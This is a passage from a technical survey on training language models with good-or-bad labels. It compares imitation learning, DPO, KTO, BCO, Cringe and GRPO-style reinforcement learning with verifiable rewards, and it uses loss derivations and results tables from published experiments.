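For good-or-bad classifiers, the generation-verification gap suggests little benefit where the response is a label or a single word, because scoring each option and choosing the best one are then almost the same task. The benefit should be larger for long responses with a simple check. Eight of the nine datasets in the comparison by Askell and colleagues fit:

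| Dataset | Response | Expected lead for the reward model | Result in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, Justice, Deontology, Virtue | A label | None | About equal |
| LAMBADA | One word | Little or none | About equal |
| Utilitarianism | A description of a scenario | Large | Reward model ahead |
| HellaSwag | The ending of a passage | Large | Reward model ahead |
| Learn to Summarize | A summary | Large | Reward model ahead |
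| Code Correctness | A program | Large, if checking is simple | About equal |

The fit is weaker support than it seems. The four ties on labels follow from the algebra of the loss functions. Sensitivity to wording also predicts that log-probability will do badly on long passages. The 2021 comparison involved only judges, so the objection by Razin and colleagues also applies to the three leads.

Code is the exception. The reward model was not well ahead there, even though programs are long and running their tests is simple. It couldn't run the tests, so it had to predict from the text whether a program would pass, which may be nearly as hard as writing a correct one. Tao and colleagues' results on software patches also suggest that judging code is hard, since a strong agent gained from a larger verifier, whereas the size of the reward model hardly mattered for the Pythia summaries.

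The verifier for school mathematics also had to judge by reading, and it clearly beat imitation. Perhaps the difference is that a worked solution shows its arithmetic line by line, while a program's text doesn't show what happens when it runs. The Anthropic team's explanation, that the model had already been trained on Python, is also compatible with the hypothesis, because the gap should shrink as a model learns more about how to generate.

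Both explanations of the code result were proposed after the fact, and with enough such explanations the hypothesis could fit almost any result. It makes a firm prediction only when someone measures the difficulty of judging and the difficulty of generating separately. For code, one could train judges and generators of several sizes on increasing numbers of labelled programs, then repeat the experiment with judges that can run the programs. If the reward model led only when it could run the programs, the 2021 tie would no longer count against the hypothesis.

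## Training the generator on fixed sets of good and bad responses

Askell and colleagues compared methods by how well they ranked existing responses. Developers can also use good-or-bad labels to change what a model writes. They don't need a separate reward model, because the generator's own probabilities can serve as scores. They collect a fixed set of labelled responses and adjust the generator until the good ones score high and the bad ones score low. If learning from bad responses adds little to imitating good ones, this method should produce no better responses than imitation learning does.

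### The implied reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually look for a generator $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r$ but stays close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model they started from. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The best generator under this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

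where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The left side is the implied reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the same quantity in a generator that is still in training. DPO puts it into the pairwise loss:

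$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_\theta(x,\,y^{\text{bad}}) - r_\theta(x,\,y^{\text{good}})}\right)$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. $Z(x)$ does not cancel when there is only one labelled response, and it differs from prompt to prompt. A loss for single labels therefore needs a reference point, a score above which a response counts as good.

If every response is either right or wrong, zero is a suitable reference point because the ideal implied reward is always positive for a correct response and negative for an incorrect one. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and $\beta = 1$. At a pass rate of 10%, the ideal implied rewards are 0.84 for a correct response and −0.16 for an incorrect one. At a pass rate of 90%, they fall to 0.07 and −0.93.

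When responses differ in quality by degree, an implied reward of zero may not separate those labeled good from those labeled bad. Zero corresponds roughly to the reference model's usual quality on the prompt, and both responses in a preference pair may be better than that. A single-label loss would still push the loser below the reference point, while the pairwise loss only requires it to score below the winner.

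### Two losses for single labels

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization takes its name from two psychologists who described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed this loss, which with its default weights is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y) - z\bigr) & \text{if the response is good} \\ 1-\sigma\bigl(z - r_\theta(x,y)\bigr) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

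The reference point $z$ is the average implied reward of the generator's own samples, which equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model. Sampling is slow, so the researchers estimate $z$ by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, and they replace negative estimates with zero.

KTO differs from ordinary classification mainly in how it treats examples that the generator gets badly wrong. The table shows how hard each loss pushes on a score at different distances from the reference point. A negative distance means the score is on the wrong side.

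| Distance from the reference point | Push from the single-label logistic loss | Push from KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

KTO barely updates the model on a response that is labeled good but has a very low score. This helps if the label is wrong, but as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, it can also keep the model from learning from hard but important examples.

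Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, kept the logistic loss and gave a reason why it should work. Let $a$ be the implied reward of a good response and $b$ that of a bad response to the same prompt. The two single-label losses add up to

$$\log(1+e^{-a}) + \log(1+e^{b}) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,b-a} + e^{-a} + e^{b}\right)$$

The pairwise loss is $\log(1+e^{\,b-a})$, which lacks the last two terms. Those terms are positive, so the classification loss is always larger. If training brings the classification loss down to 0.1, the pairwise loss must be below 0.1.

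Despite the bound, one loss can fall without the other. In the first worked example, subtracting 0.7 from both scores lowered the summed single-label loss but left the pairwise loss unchanged.

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) applies the same kind of shift. The two extra terms are smallest when the midpoint of the scores is zero, and 0.7 was the midpoint in that example. BCO subtracts a value $\delta$, halfway between the average score of the good responses and the average score of the bad ones:

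$$L_{\text{BCO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\bigl[\log \sigma(r_\theta - \delta)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\bigl[w(x)\log \sigma(\delta - r_\theta)\bigr]$$

If each prompt had its own $\delta$, midway between the good response's score $a$ and the bad response's score $b$, the two losses would add up to $2\log(1+e^{-(a-b)/2})$. This sum depends only on the difference between the scores, so classification would become a kind of pairwise training. BCO uses one $\delta$ for the whole dataset, which leaves an error on prompts where all the scores are unusually high or low.

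The weight $w(x)$ corrects for differences between the prompts in the good and bad examples. The bound assumes that good and bad responses answer the same prompts, but users might mostly approve of a chatbot's writing and disapprove of its code. The weight is the prompt's density ratio between the good and bad examples. A small classifier estimates this ratio from the prompt alone.

Jung and colleagues tested BCO on labels that did not come from comparisons. They took GPT-3.5's responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses from several language models, and labelled a response good if it had the top helpfulness rating and bad otherwise. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with plain classification beat GPT-3.5's responses 12.2% of the time. The shift alone raised this to 13.8%, the weights alone to 14.8%, and both together to 16.2%.

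### How KTO compared with imitation and DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion on a mixture of three preference datasets. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with the ones that imitation learning would have copied. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, the established methods that also learn from bad responses gave almost no improvement over imitation alone. This included DPO, which learns from preference pairs, so binary labels can't be the reason.

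One of the methods gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected response −1, and limited how far each update could move the generator. It matched DPO on every model except the largest Llama, where it did much worse. KTO matched or beat DPO at every size. Without the imitation stage, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, although the difference was statistically significant only at 7 and 30 billion parameters.

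The largest gap appeared after training Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on UltraFeedback. The tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
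| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| KTO with a logistic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 |

All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests the test used only 200 problems. Each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO is too large to be due to chance, but the 3.5-point difference between the two main versions of KTO could be.

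The version in the last row of the table used the same binary labels and reference point as KTO, but with the ordinary classification loss. It scored about the same as DPO on both GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. KTO's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from giving little weight to examples that the model gets badly wrong, not from binary labels as such. A pairwise loss that did the same might have worked equally well.

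The labels were also not naturally binary. The researchers split each preference pair into a "good" winner and a "bad" loser, so "good" meant "better than another response", even in tests that later removed some of the responses. One test kept only one response per prompt, to check whether KTO needed both. On the OpenAssistant dataset this removed 72% of the training data, yet a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters still won 63.1% of comparisons, against 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, so this is better evidence that KTO can match DPO than that it beats it. In another test, the researchers discarded 90% of the good responses and gave the rest more weight, and KTO still did better than DPO.

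The comparison with imitation has another weakness, because KTO learned from additional text as well as from bad examples. In the Pythia and Llama experiments, the imitation baseline copied only a subset of the preferred responses. In the Zephyr experiment, the baseline appears to be the starting model, which had learned by imitation from a different dataset, UltraChat. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not report a score for Zephyr trained to copy UltraFeedback's preferred responses.

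### When pairs did better

Earlier work at Meta had found pairs more useful than binary labels. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, compared two versions of the Cringe loss. The binary version applies the imitation loss to good responses. For each token of a bad response, it samples an alternative from the tokens that the model also considers likely, and trains the model to prefer the alternative:

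$$\log\left(1+e^{\,s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{alt}}}\right)$$

where $s_{\text{bad}}$ and $s_{\text{alt}}$ are the logits of the two tokens. Merely lowering the probability of the bad token could raise the probability of rare or nonsensical ones, and the alternative guards against this. The pairwise version uses the same loss but multiplies it by a factor that shrinks towards zero once the good response is much more probable than the bad one. Training can then concentrate on pairs that the model still gets wrong.

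The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark with 10,000 human comparisons. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the Llama model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training | Win rate, % |
|---|---|
| Imitation of 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7 |
| Imitation of 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2 |
| Binary Cringe | 45.9 |
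| DPO | 50.2 |
| Pairwise Cringe | 52.0 |

After a second round with new responses labelled by a reward model, binary Cringe reached 47.7% and pairwise Cringe reached 54.7%. So binary labels did much better than imitation, even when imitation had five times as many demonstrations, but pairs did better than binary labels.

The two versions were closer on a task with a clear rule. Xu and colleagues labelled a text bad if it repeated any sequence of three tokens. A GPT-2 model trained to imitate human text repeated about 15 such sequences per response, compared with 0.9 in human responses, so imitation had not taught it to avoid repetition. One round of binary Cringe reduced the model's count to 1.18 and one round of pairwise Cringe reduced it to 1.39, but the pairwise version kept more word overlap with the human responses.

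The most careful comparison of the two kinds of loss is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025). It compares four pairwise losses, including DPO, with four "pointwise" losses, which handle each response separately. Every model first went through an imitation stage, and all methods used the same preference pairs. In most experiments the researchers tried at least six values of $\beta$ and several learning rates for each method, and reported its best result.

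| Model and test | Imitation | Pointwise losses | Pairwise losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, summaries | 35.6 | 87.2–92.6 | 90.2–91.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion, Arena-Hard | 2.6 | 13.5–17.3 | 19.0–21.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion, mathematics | 22.2 | 28.4–29.4 | 28.9–30.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion, mathematics | 24.0 | 30.8–31.0 | 31.5–32.8 |

The first two rows show win rates, and the last two show average accuracy on six sets of problems. Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The two kinds of loss differed little on the 3-billion-parameter model and on mathematics with the smaller Qwen model. In all four rows, their results are much closer to each other than to those of imitation.

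The researchers did not test KTO or BCO, but one of their pointwise losses, APO-Zero, is the same as KTO with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero, apart from a constant. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the reference point to zero when KTO follows imitation of the same good responses. APO-Zero had the highest Arena-Hard score of the pointwise losses on the Llama model, 17.3%, but scored below all four pairwise losses.

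Tuning probably explains part of the disagreement with the KTO results. Jung and colleagues, for instance, set $\beta$ to 0.1 for every method. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best value for DPO on UltraFeedback and found 0.005 for the Mistral model and 0.003 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Tuning also helps classification losses. On summaries, it raised the win rate by 43.4 points for the simplest pointwise loss and by 7.0 points for its pairwise counterpart.

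Ethayarajh and colleagues predicted that DPO would work better on clean, consistent preferences and KTO on noisy or contradictory ones, and they attributed KTO's lead on UltraFeedback to noise. But the Llama and Mistral models in the later comparison also trained on UltraFeedback, and training on pairs worked better for them, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste model capacity on fitting the general level of the scores for each prompt, which pairwise losses ignore. They expect pairwise losses to have an advantage at intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and neither loss helps much on very hard ones. They support this with experiments on tiny artificial networks, but they judged the difficulty of the real tasks after seeing the results.

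Their data also favour pairwise losses. A label made by splitting a pair contains no information about absolute quality, the only thing a single-label loss could use that a pairwise loss could not. The comparison shows that pairs shouldn't be broken up without a reason, but not how naturally binary labels would compare with pairs that cost the same to collect.

### When imitation kept up

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO, KTO and two other methods on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained by imitation on UltraChat. The imitation-trained model scored 60.9 on MMLU, and further training with any of the four methods lowered this to between 59.1 and 59.9. On reasoning, question answering and truthfulness, KTO did better than imitation alone, while the other three methods did about as well as imitation. KTO's clearest gain was on GSM8K.

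The MMLU result is weak evidence in favour of imitation, because the same four methods scored 62.3 to 63.1 when Saeidi and colleagues applied them to the base model without an imitation stage. MMLU mainly tests knowledge from pretraining, and neither kind of training on chat responses is likely to add much to it.

A more serious case is when the negative examples aren't really bad. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write like a particular user, with that user's texts as the good examples and other people's texts as the bad ones. On all five tasks, the output of models trained with KTO and BCO had less single-word overlap with what the user had actually written than the output of models trained by imitation. For reviews, the overlap scores were 0.319 for imitation, 0.315 for BCO and 0.298 for KTO.

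The trouble is that other people's reviews are also competent reviews. Lowering their probability discourages relevant, grammatical writing along with other people's habits. The remedy assumes that a share $\alpha$ of the other users' texts resembles what the target user would write. Let $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ be the classification losses for treating a text as good and as bad. The corrected loss is

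$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell^+] + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max\bigl\{0,\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell^-] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\ell^-]\bigr\}$$

The subtraction removes the part of the penalty that falls on writing the user shares with everyone else. With this change, binary training scored 0.353 on reviews, compared with 0.335 for a method based on DPO. It also beat imitation on all five tasks, even though the measure naturally favours imitation. Ma and colleagues got better results than imitation only after accounting for what the "bad" labels meant.

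### Does this contradict the 2021 finding?

Binary labels clearly improved generators in several of these experiments. The cleanest example is a smaller test by Gorbatovski and colleagues, where imitation and the other methods all used the UltraFeedback dataset. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to copy the preferred responses had a length-corrected win rate of 6.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Further training with a loss that classifies good and bad responses separately raised this to 16.4%, and using DPO for that second step instead raised it to 23.4%. The imitation model had already copied the preferred responses from the same dataset, so new text can't easily explain the gain.

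But UltraFeedback ranks responses of varying quality, and Askell and colleagues had found that imitation does badly on such data. Splitting the pairs changes the form of the labels without making the task right-or-wrong. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, derived how much a generator can gain by copying the winners of comparisons between its own samples. A perfect imitator's win rate against the original generator is

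$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,\text{Var}(\bar p)$$

where $\bar p$ is a response's average chance of beating another sample from the original generator, and the variance is over that generator's responses, averaged across prompts. With a perfect judge and no ties, the variance is 1/12 and the win rate is two thirds, the same limit that Beirami and colleagues found for the best of two samples. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, the win rate is only 56%. Methods that also push down the losers don't have this limit, so a large lead over imitation on chat is what one would expect.

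These experiments also measure something different from the 2021 ones. A generator can learn to rank the responses in its training set without becoming more likely to write the good ones. Suppose a good and a bad response each have a probability of 10%, and training lowers these to 2% and 0.1%. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.049, even though the good response is now a fifth as likely. The probability of responses outside the pair has risen from 80% to 97.9%, and those responses may be better or worse. Zhang and Ranganath use this kind of reallocation to explain why a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate.

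A classification loss with its reference point fixed at zero would reveal the problem in this example, since the sum of the two single-label losses rises from 1.386 to 1.802. Subtracting the midpoint of the two scores, as BCO does on average, would hide the problem, because the sum would instead fall to 0.404.

Mathematics comes closest to conflicting with the 2021 result, because the answers are right or wrong. KTO gained 14.5 points over imitation on GSM8K, and the pointwise losses gained 6 to 7 points on the Qwen models. But neither set of results includes a baseline trained simply to imitate the good responses from the pairs. UltraFeedback also covers far more than mathematics, so many of the "good" labels behind KTO's gain did not indicate correctness.

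The 2021 tie on binary data therefore doesn't extend to writing in general, but these experiments don't overturn it for ranking correct and incorrect responses. A direct test would label one generator's solutions to a set of problems as correct or incorrect, based on their answers. One copy of the generator would imitate the correct solutions, and another would train on the correct and incorrect ones together. Such experiments are more common in reinforcement learning, where the generator keeps producing new solutions as it trains.

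## Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards

When a program can check answers, a generator can train on its own responses. It writes several solutions to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the right ones, lowers that of the wrong ones, or does both. The updated generator then writes new solutions. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, spread quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. In the method's simplest form, failures add nothing on average to what the model learns from its successes, even though this looks like the clearest case of a model learning from its failures.

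### The policy gradient is an imitation gradient

Let $p$ be the generator's pass rate on a prompt. If a correct response earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the expected reward is $p$. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of this quantity, called the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = p\; g_{\text{good}}$$

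Here $g_{\text{good}}$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the generator's correct samples. Imitation learning on those samples would move the model in this direction, so the expected policy gradient is the imitation gradient times the pass rate.

Let $g_{\text{bad}}$ be the same average over the incorrect samples. The self-play proof showed that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over all of a model's own samples, which means that

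$$p\, g_{\text{good}} + (1-p)\, g_{\text{bad}} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p\, g_{\text{good}} = -(1-p)\, g_{\text{bad}}$$

The left side of the last equation is the expected step from rewarding correct samples and ignoring incorrect ones. The right side is the expected step from penalising incorrect samples and ignoring correct ones. They are equal, so two copies of a model, one trained each way, would take the same first step on average.

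In this example, a prompt has a pass rate of 25% and only three possible responses. A and B are correct, with probabilities of 20% and 5%, and C is wrong, with a probability of 75%. The table shows how much each update changes the logits of the three responses.

| Update | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward a sample of A | +0.80 | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| Reward a sample of B | −0.20 | +0.95 | −0.75 |
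| Penalise a sample of C | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Average if only correct samples count | +0.15 | +0.0375 | −0.1875 |
| Average if only wrong samples count | +0.15 | +0.0375 | −0.1875 |

Imitating the correct samples would give a step four times as large in the same direction (+0.60, +0.15 and −0.75). Giving correct samples +1 and wrong ones −1 doubles the average step, which a higher learning rate would also do.

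### Where the equality ends

The equality holds for averages over unlimited samples from the current model, but real training uses only a handful per prompt. If the model answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, a batch of eight samples will contain no correct response about two-thirds of the time, and a method that ignores wrong responses then learns nothing from that prompt.

Updates from single samples are also noisy. In the table, a reward for A widens the gap between the logits of A and B by 0.85 and a reward for B narrows it by 1.15, whereas a penalty for C always widens it by 0.15. This noise can make a model's answers less varied, even if the model already answers a prompt correctly every time, giving A 80% of the time and B 20%. Rewarding correct responses then has no effect on average, but any real batch contains slightly too many of one answer and makes that answer more likely.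 The next batch comes from the shifted model and nothing corrects the shift, so the model can drift towards a single answer. Penalising wrong responses causes no drift here, because the model gives no wrong responses.

Most methods reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of the samples for that prompt. At a pass rate of 25%, a correct response then counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. The average update keeps the same direction, but wrong responses now contribute a share of it equal to the pass rate. That share is 25% here and would be 90% on a prompt that the model gets right 90% of the time.

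Sampling is slow, so developers often update the model several times on one batch. After the first update, the samples come from an older version of the model, and the two sides no longer cancel. A common correction multiplies each token's term by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. Extreme ratios make training unstable, so many methods also use clipping, which removes a token's contribution once the ratio has moved far enough. With a limit of 0.2, this happens when a token in a correct response has become 20% more probable, or a token in a wrong response 20% less probable. Many losses also average over the tokens in each response, which gives long responses less weight per token and breaks the cancellation even with fresh samples.

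Methods also differ in how much weight they give to easy and hard prompts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, gives each sample for a prompt the weight

$$w = \frac{r - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r$ is the sample's reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation changes the multiplier on the imitation gradient from $p$ to $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Copying every correct sample gives the same multiplier as the plain policy gradient, but copying just one correct sample per prompt treats nearly all prompts alike:

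| Pass rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | One correct sample kept out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.73 | 1.00 |

None of this applies to demonstrations that a person or another model wrote. Their average gradient reflects every difference between the demonstrator and the generator, such as style and length, as well as whatever makes the answers correct.

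### Repeatedly copying one's own correct answers

If the algebra is a good guide, many rounds of filtered imitation should come close to full reinforcement learning. Filtered imitation is the rejection sampling described earlier, with a checker that discards wrong answers. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared this method with several reinforcement learning algorithms. They used about 860,000 mathematics problems and drew four answers to each of 1,024 problems per round. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

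| Training | Wrong answers used? | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Filtered imitation | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Filtered imitation with ratios and clipping | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce (rewards of +1 and −1) | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce without all-right or all-wrong groups | Yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

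Reinforce is the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and PPO (proximal policy optimization) adds a second network that estimates a baseline.

Filtered imitation already uses labels to pick out correct answers, and it already trains on fresh samples. GRPO also trains on the wrong answers. Once both methods used ratios and clipping, GRPO led by 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other. Correcting for out-of-date samples made a larger difference, raising filtered imitation by 3.8 and 1.7 points, respectively.

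A model trained to copy all its samples without filtering them would not change on average, by the same zero-sum identity. The large gains over the starting models therefore depend on the labels, but a method can get nearly all of those gains by using the labels to filter samples.

Training on wrong answers sometimes hurt performance. Reinforce scored 2.2 and 3.4 points below the better version of filtered imitation. Xiong and colleagues traced most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce to a side effect of its formula. When every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the group's mean, so the group drops out of training. The normalisation itself made little difference. On a problem the model almost never solves, the expected update is tiny, but each penalty still moves the weights, so the actual update is almost all noise.

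Filtered imitation learned faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds and then fell behind. Its entropy had dropped quickly, and the researchers attribute the later slowdown to this loss of variety. Their explanation fits the drift described above.

Experiments on smaller models appear to contradict this near-tie. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, removed parts of GRPO one at a time. They trained on 1,800 school mathematics problems from GSM8K with eight answers to each, and gave a small extra reward for correct formatting. These are the accuracies on the GSM8K test problems:

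| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 37.9 | 61.1 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 43.0 | 71.0 |
| GRPO, above-average answers only | 35.6 | 41.3 | 70.6 |
| GRPO without ratios or clipping | 53.1 | 43.3 | 72.7 |
| The same, with the raw reward | 44.7 | 41.1 | 63.6 |
| Imitation of the top-ranked answer | 14.1 | 41.8 | 67.0 |

Negative feedback was essential for the smallest model Carrino and colleagues tested, which got worse without it. They conclude that it is essential in general, but dropping the below-average answers lowered the other two models' scores by 1.7 and 0.4 points, which is about the size of the sampling error.

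In the raw-reward row, the reward is never negative, and for each prompt the average update direction is the same as in the version with a baseline. Yet the raw-reward version scored 2.2 to 9.1 points lower. Both versions had the same kind of labels and samples, so the difference must come from noise and from the weighting of prompts. Some of the apparent benefit of negative examples may therefore come from using a baseline.

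Imitation did very badly on the smallest model. As Carrino and colleagues describe it, the method copies the top-ranked answer to every prompt, even when all eight answers are wrong. Xiong and colleagues instead kept mainly correct answers.

The two studies also differ on clipping. Xiong and colleagues found that using the ratios without clipping was worse than using neither. Carrino and colleagues found clipping unnecessary, but their method also removed the ratios, which are what clipping acts on.

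### Training only on wrong answers

If rewards and penalties have the same average effect, a model should be able to improve without ever training on a correct answer. Zhu, Xia and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), using the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used 7,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, with eight answers to each, and trained one version of the model on only the correct answers and another on only the wrong ones. The table shows the share of test problems for which at least one of $k$ samples was correct.

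| Training | MATH, $k=1$ | MATH, $k=256$ | AIME 2025, $k=1$ | AIME 2025, $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

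With one sample per problem, the two one-sided methods scored within 1.6 points of each other, roughly as expected from the algebra. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained on correct answers solved fewer MATH problems than the untrained model, while the model trained on wrong answers solved at least as many. The AIME results show the same pattern but are less reliable, because AIME has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 points.

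This matters for selection, and it resembles the loss of coverage that Cobbe and colleagues saw when they trained a generator too long on human solutions.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference token by token. Rewarding a sampled token lowers the logits of all the others, including those that would have led to another correct solution. Penalising a token raises the others in proportion to their current probability, and the penalties stop once the model stops making mistakes. This describes individual updates accurately, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of update have the same average on fresh samples. Noise, reused samples or other departures from the theory must also contribute. Noise is a good candidate, since the researchers had to switch off the baseline for both one-sided methods because subtracting the mean from a batch of identical rewards, such as all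 +1, would remove the learning signal.

The gap was larger for Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained and tested with its long-reasoning mode off. Training on wrong answers brought the model to 94.0% on MATH with one sample, close to the 94.5% it reaches with that mode on. GRPO brought it to 93.9%, and training on correct answers alone didn't improve it.

These results call for caution because all the models came from the Qwen family, which is strong at mathematics before any such training. PPO and GRPO also had a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which the one-sided methods did not. After several hundred updates, training on wrong answers alone noticeably reduced performance, but adding correct answers at a tenth of the weight prevented this.

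The results also seem to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' finding that all-wrong groups are harmful, because training on wrong answers includes those groups. Their problems ranged up to olympiad level, and they drew only four samples for each, so more of their all-wrong groups may have come from problems the model could not solve.

The size of the gains also depends on how researchers measure the starting model. Zhu and colleagues scored the model at 63.2% on MATH before training, and their best trained model at 76.6%. Xiong and colleagues, who used a 500-problem subset and a higher sampling temperature, scored it at 41.3% before training and their best trained model at 81.9%. Part of the larger gain probably comes from the model becoming less erratic at high temperature rather than better at mathematics.

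### Whose answers the model copies

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had already separated the benefit of training on a model's own answers from the benefit of training on negative examples. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, they had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to imitate the solutions, then had these models solve the same problems and kept up to four correct solutions to each. Training on the model's own solutions worked as well as training on twice as many problems with solutions from the stronger models.

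Even with just one solution per problem, the model's own solutions were more than 1 percentage point better than those from GPT-4 and Gemini, so having several solutions per problem was not the main reason for the gain. The model's own solutions also had a higher probability under the base model, and Setlur and colleagues suggest that the base model could fit them without memorising. The training included no wrong answers, so this gain did not come from learning to discriminate.

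Comparisons between reinforcement learning and imitation of human solutions also depend on which solutions the model imitates. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 worked solutions and tested it on 256 competition problems. When the solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length, the trained model solved 19.3% of the test problems on a single attempt. When experienced human problem solvers wrote the solutions to the same training problems, it solved between 3.9% and 5.5%, although the volunteers had revised their work three times to make their reasoning more explicit. The researchers think the human solutions were harder to learn from because they came from several people with different styles.

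### Copying wrong answers

Du and colleagues also trained a model on 50 QwQ solutions that ended in the wrong answer. It solved 21.2% of the problems, slightly more than the model trained on correct solutions. When answers were chosen by a vote over 64 attempts, both models solved 33.6%. Choosing correct solutions therefore had no measurable benefit in this experiment. With so few examples, the model was probably learning to work in long, self-checking steps, which wrong solutions demonstrate just as well.

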